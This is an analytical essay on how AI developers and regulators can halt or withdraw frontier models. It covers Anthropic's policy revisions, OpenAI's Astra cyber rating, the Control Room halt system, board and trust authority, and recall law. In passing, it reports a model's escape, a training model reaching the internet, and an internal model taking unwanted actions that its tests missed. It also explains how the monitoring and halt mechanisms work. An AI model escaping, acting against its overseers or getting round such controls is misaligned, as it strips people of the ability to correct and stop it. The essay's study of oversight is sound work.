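Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy. He also accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. Zvi Mowshowitz's critical *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* treats the change as going back on earlier commitments, and notes that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made them. Research on escalation suggests that newcomers find it easier to abandon a failing product, so they may also find it easier to abandon an inconvenient promise.

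Anthropic's board must approve changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company publishes each new version by the date it takes effect. A stricter rule would say that if a change weakens a condition, the weaker version applies only to models whose training starts after the change. Executives could then still correct a bad rule, but they couldn't use the change to release a model that was already awaiting release.

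State law adds some force, since California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. But holding companies to their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic addresses SB 53's requirements in a separate document. OpenAI does the same for Californian and European law in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which in some cases also covers models used only inside the company.

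### How OpenAI applied its trigger to Astra

An early commentary on OpenAI's 2023 draft, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, supported committing in advance to make development depend on test results but criticized the thresholds as too high. By August 2026, a model was close to one of those thresholds.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks dangerous abilities in three areas, including cybersecurity. When OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, it kept Astra jobs on hold until they met its strictest security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber risk. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating. With suitable tools, the model could find unknown flaws in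 many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI described stronger safeguards for release, and customers were using Astra before the end of the month.

The trigger probably affected what OpenAI did, since the rating brought specific requirements. But the Hugging Face breach only weeks earlier also gave it reason to act. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, linked the August slowdown to a model's escape. OpenAI also decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough, so the case doesn't show what would happen if a safety team and the chief executive disagreed.

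In September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. This is good evidence that the company will hold back a finished model even at some loss to itself. But the earlier Astra remained on sale, so no customer lost anything and the sales staff still had a flagship model to sell. Withdrawing the earlier model over the same concerns would have been a harder test of the company's willingness to act on them.

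On September 28, OpenAI proposed safety cases for frontier training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Regulators expect such arguments in nuclear power. Requiring one puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. Before the Challenger launch, a safety case would have required NASA's managers to show that the cold was harmless, and they had no evidence for that.

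OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration because each new level of ability brings hard-to-predict behavior. Its guidelines so far cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misaligned behavior. A safety case would also be a weak check if the team waiting to launch wrote it and a friendly executive judged it.

### The ability to stop and the willingness to stop

OpenAI has made it much easier to stop research work. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks jobs using its models and can halt their output within 35 seconds of a decision to do so. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), monitoring software or a person first marks a job as stopped. The next time the job requests output from a model, the machine running the model checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request. The 35 seconds come from a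 temporary store of earlier permissions, which takes that long to update.

The system covers all of OpenAI's research jobs on frontier models, and the company is extending it to other research. It is separate from OpenAI's public services, which the company says run on a more centralized design and already have procedures for taking models down, 凤凰网 reports.

A faulty model can keep doing harm until its developer notices the fault, decides what to do and carries out the decision. A halt system shortens only the last step. With OpenAI's sycophantic April 2025 update, the decision to revert took about three days and the rollback about one, so a system that could halt the model in 35 seconds would have shortened users' exposure by about a day at most.

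People who have the authority to stop work may not use it. On the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in 2010, any worker had the authority to stop the job, but nobody did despite several warning signs, and an explosion killed 11 people. US government investigators later listed the crew's failure to stop work among the contributing causes. When a project is behind schedule, workers may fear looking foolish or assume that someone more senior has already considered the danger.

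A well-chosen default can reduce the courage needed to stop work. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, research jobs lose permission to run until it is working again. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) adds that OpenAI automatically stops a training job if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. In both cases, someone has to decide to continue, and the people who want the work to go on have to ask. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts has much the same effect. But a company's leaders choose the defaults and can change them, and no published default would switch off a profitable product.

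### OpenAI's board in November 2023

The clearest test of formal authority at an AI company was OpenAI's dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. A nonprofit board controlled the company and had the legal power to dismiss him. Most of its six directors held no shares in the company, and investors could not vote them out. On Friday, November 17, four directors used that power, saying that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board.

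Altman's dismissal took effect at once, but the directors could not make it last. They gave staff and investors almost no explanation. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no vote on its board, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him. By Monday evening more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, signed it too. Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return, and three of the four left the board.

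Resource dependence explains this better than formal authority does. The directors had formal control of the company, but it needed its researchers to operate, and they could work elsewhere. Many also stood to lose money because Altman's dismissal endangered a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at $86 billion. Loyalty to him, anger at the lack of explanation and pressure from colleagues presumably mattered too, but nobody has measured how much each contributed.

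The episode is still weak evidence about stopping a dangerous model. A law firm's review concluded in March 2024 that the board had acted within its authority, and that it acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of its work. Employees who would quit over the loss of a popular leader might accept the loss of one model, especially if the board showed them evidence of harm and kept the rest of the company running. The OpenAI directors asked employees to accept a much larger loss with much less explanation.

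One of the directors, Helen Toner, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If so, the board had a version of the problem Vaughan found at NASA. A body that relies on executives for information may be unable to tell when to use its power over them.

OpenAI has since created a narrower authority to stop releases. In 2024 it gave a committee of directors the power to delay a launch over safety concerns, and it confirmed in a 2025 agreement with California's attorney general that the committee can halt a release. Staff are less likely to resign over a delayed launch than over a dismissed leader. But the committee has not publicly overruled OpenAI's executives.

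### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's arrangement, like OpenAI's in 2023, gives power to people without a financial stake. According to Anthropic's stock market filing, they are trustees who can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors, and their trust's special shares carry no claim on profits. A company owned by the seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

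The trustees cannot switch off a model themselves. They would have to persuade the directors to do so, or replace enough directors to change the board's decision. The directors could then instruct the chief executive or dismiss him. This process might work in a dispute lasting months, but it is far too slow when a model is already causing harm.

The trustees should at least be better informed than OpenAI's directors were. Anthropic's policy entitles them to regular briefings on training, tests and risks. Since April 2026, they have also been able to demand an outside review of a risk report, and they approve the reviewers. If Anthropic wants to proceed mainly because its competitors are taking similar risks, both the board and the trust must approve the report. This is the closest thing the trustees have to a veto, but it depends on the company admitting that this is its main reason.

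Staff can also raise concerns. Anthropic shares complete risk reports with at least 200 employees and accepts anonymous complaints about breaches of its policy. A complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer can go to a member of the board. These measures do more to prevent missed warnings than to overcome internal interests, because the people who receive a warning may still prefer not to act on it.

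The pressures that defeated OpenAI's board could arise at Anthropic. Its business partners mostly hold non-voting shares, but Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI either. Employees have valuable shares and, together with the founders, may be able to overrule the trust. But employees who joined because they worry about dangerous AI might side with trustees who gave a convincing safety reason.

The trustees have never publicly removed a director, dismissed a chief executive or forced Anthropic to withdraw a model. They could rehearse a withdrawal by asking the company to take a minor model out of service for a day and timing how long the request took to reach someone who could carry it out. The rehearsal would not show whether staff would accept the loss of the flagship model.

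### Regulators' powers to remove a product

An outside regulator doesn't need the staff's goodwill to stay in office. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to use Article 93 of the EU's AI Act to request that a provider restrict the availability of a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $30 billion in revenue, the maximum is $900 million. The flagship model in the fallback example brings in that much in 90 days, so the threat of a fine is a stronger reason to accept a short suspension than a permanent withdrawal.

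The Commission may first open a structured dialogue with the provider, and can make the provider's promises binding instead of pressing for withdrawal. It can also conduct its own evaluation of a model. These steps reduce the risk of a mistake but could take far longer than a fast-moving incident allows. The power is only four months old, so there is no record of how quickly it works.

American law on other products shows how much the procedure matters.

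| Product | What the regulator can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | Order a recall after an initial finding and a chance for the maker to reply | An investigation of airbag inflators made by ARC began in 2015; the maker refused a recall request in 2023, and the case was still open in early 2025 |
| Most prescription drugs | Ask for a recall, or withdraw approval after offering a hearing | Makena, for preventing premature birth, failed a trial in 2019 and lost its approval in 2023 |
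| Aircraft | Ground planes immediately | The FAA grounded 171 Boeing 737 MAX 9s in January 2024, the day after a panel blew out in flight |

Regulators rarely have to use their full powers over cars and drugs, because most manufacturers recall products themselves. Merck, for example, withdrew Vioxx without an order. The threat of an order may speed up such decisions, though the research on recall timing described earlier still found long delays. Cases in which a company fights are the slowest, and they matter most for overcoming resistance.

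The US health secretary can immediately suspend approval of a drug that poses an imminent hazard, but has apparently done so only once, with the diabetes drug phenformin in 1977. The FAA can also ground aircraft immediately, but it was slower to ground the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 than the 737 MAX 9 in 2024. Speed evidently depends on whether governments, as well as companies, are willing to act. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models took effect within hours, faster than most recalls of physical products could.

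Regulators can also come to favor the industry they oversee, which political scientists call capture. A House committee concluded in 2020 that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own experts in Boeing's favor. The FAA had also delegated much of the MAX's certification to Boeing's employees. In 2005, after the advisory panel on Vioxx voted 17 to 15 that the drug could return, the *New York Times* reported that ten members had recently consulted for makers of such painkillers. Nine of the ten voted for Vioxx, and without them all the panel would have voted 14 to 8 against it. A few members with conflicts of interest can therefore decide a close vote, though this doesn't prove they were biased, because companies tend to hire experts who already think well of a drug.

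Regulators can be slow because they lack good information and analysis, even when industry hasn't captured them. GM withheld information from the car safety agency, and a 2015 government audit criticized the agency's own data and analysis. AI regulators could have the same difficulties, since developers know their models best and can outbid governments for staff. Regulators with their own testing laboratories would depend less on what companies tell them.

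### What easy withdrawal costs

If a company or government can remove a model easily, it will sometimes remove a good one. Suppose staff find an average of 20 dangerous answers in each day's sample of conversations, and a rule requires them to withdraw the model if they find 30 or more. If such answers occur independently, chance alone will trigger the rule on about 2% of days, or roughly eight times a year. Businesses would soon stop building on a model withdrawn that often.

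Withdrawing a model suddenly can harm some users. Hospitals that lost access to Anthropic's models in June could not use them to look for security flaws, and people who had come to depend on GPT-4o were distressed when it disappeared. Users may also switch to a worse product. Even the emergency order on phenformin gave doctors about 90 days to move patients to other treatments.

Easy rollback might make developers less careful before a launch. A product team that can undo an update within a day has less reason to spend another week testing it. Testing less may make sense for faults that show up quickly, but it doesn't for faults that take months to appear or do irreversible harm.

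Governments can also misuse the power. An official could call a model dangerous to punish its developer or help a rival. Anthropic had already lost government business after refusing to allow some uses of its models, so companies have reason to worry. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with customers approved one at a time, as Stan reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (2026). Officials cited security. The same procedure could let them favor some customers, though Stan's report contains no evidence that they did.

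This objection has become more pressing because American lawmakers are promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji explain in *AI Kill Switches* (2026) that some proposals would let officials order a shutdown. They point out that disconnecting one chip is very different from cutting power to a data center, and that broader measures cause more collateral damage. They want officials to ask which measure would stop the incident with the least disruption, who controls it and how to check that it worked.

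Graded responses, such as the deployment corrections described at the start, reduce many of these drawbacks. In the example with 20 dangerous answers a day, one bad day could lead to extra filters, and a second in a row to a rollback. Chance alone would then cause a rollback about once every six years. If the true rate doubled to 40, the first two days would still both be bad about 92% of the time. In exchange for the greater accuracy, users would face one more day of harm, partly reduced by the extra filters.

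OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a graded approach to controlling an internal model trained for long tasks. After the model took unwanted actions that earlier tests had missed, the company paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and restored limited use. The monitor can now pause a single session, and the user can resume it after a false alarm. OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved and found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. It judged all the missed actions to be minor. But letting users resume sessions leaves part of the decision with the person who wants the work done, and a user in a hurry might resume too readily.

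Product teams could also use partial measures to avoid withdrawing a model. They could propose another filter each time someone called for withdrawal, much as GM's engineers kept considering cheaper repairs. To prevent that, the company could set a deadline for each partial measure to work, and withdraw the model if it doesn't.

Graded responses do less to prevent political misuse, because an official acting in bad faith can choose the harshest measure. Time limits and independent review would help more. When an American court issues a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, the order normally expires within 14 days unless the court extends it. An emergency order against an AI model could likewise stop the model immediately but lapse unless the government proved its case to a judge.
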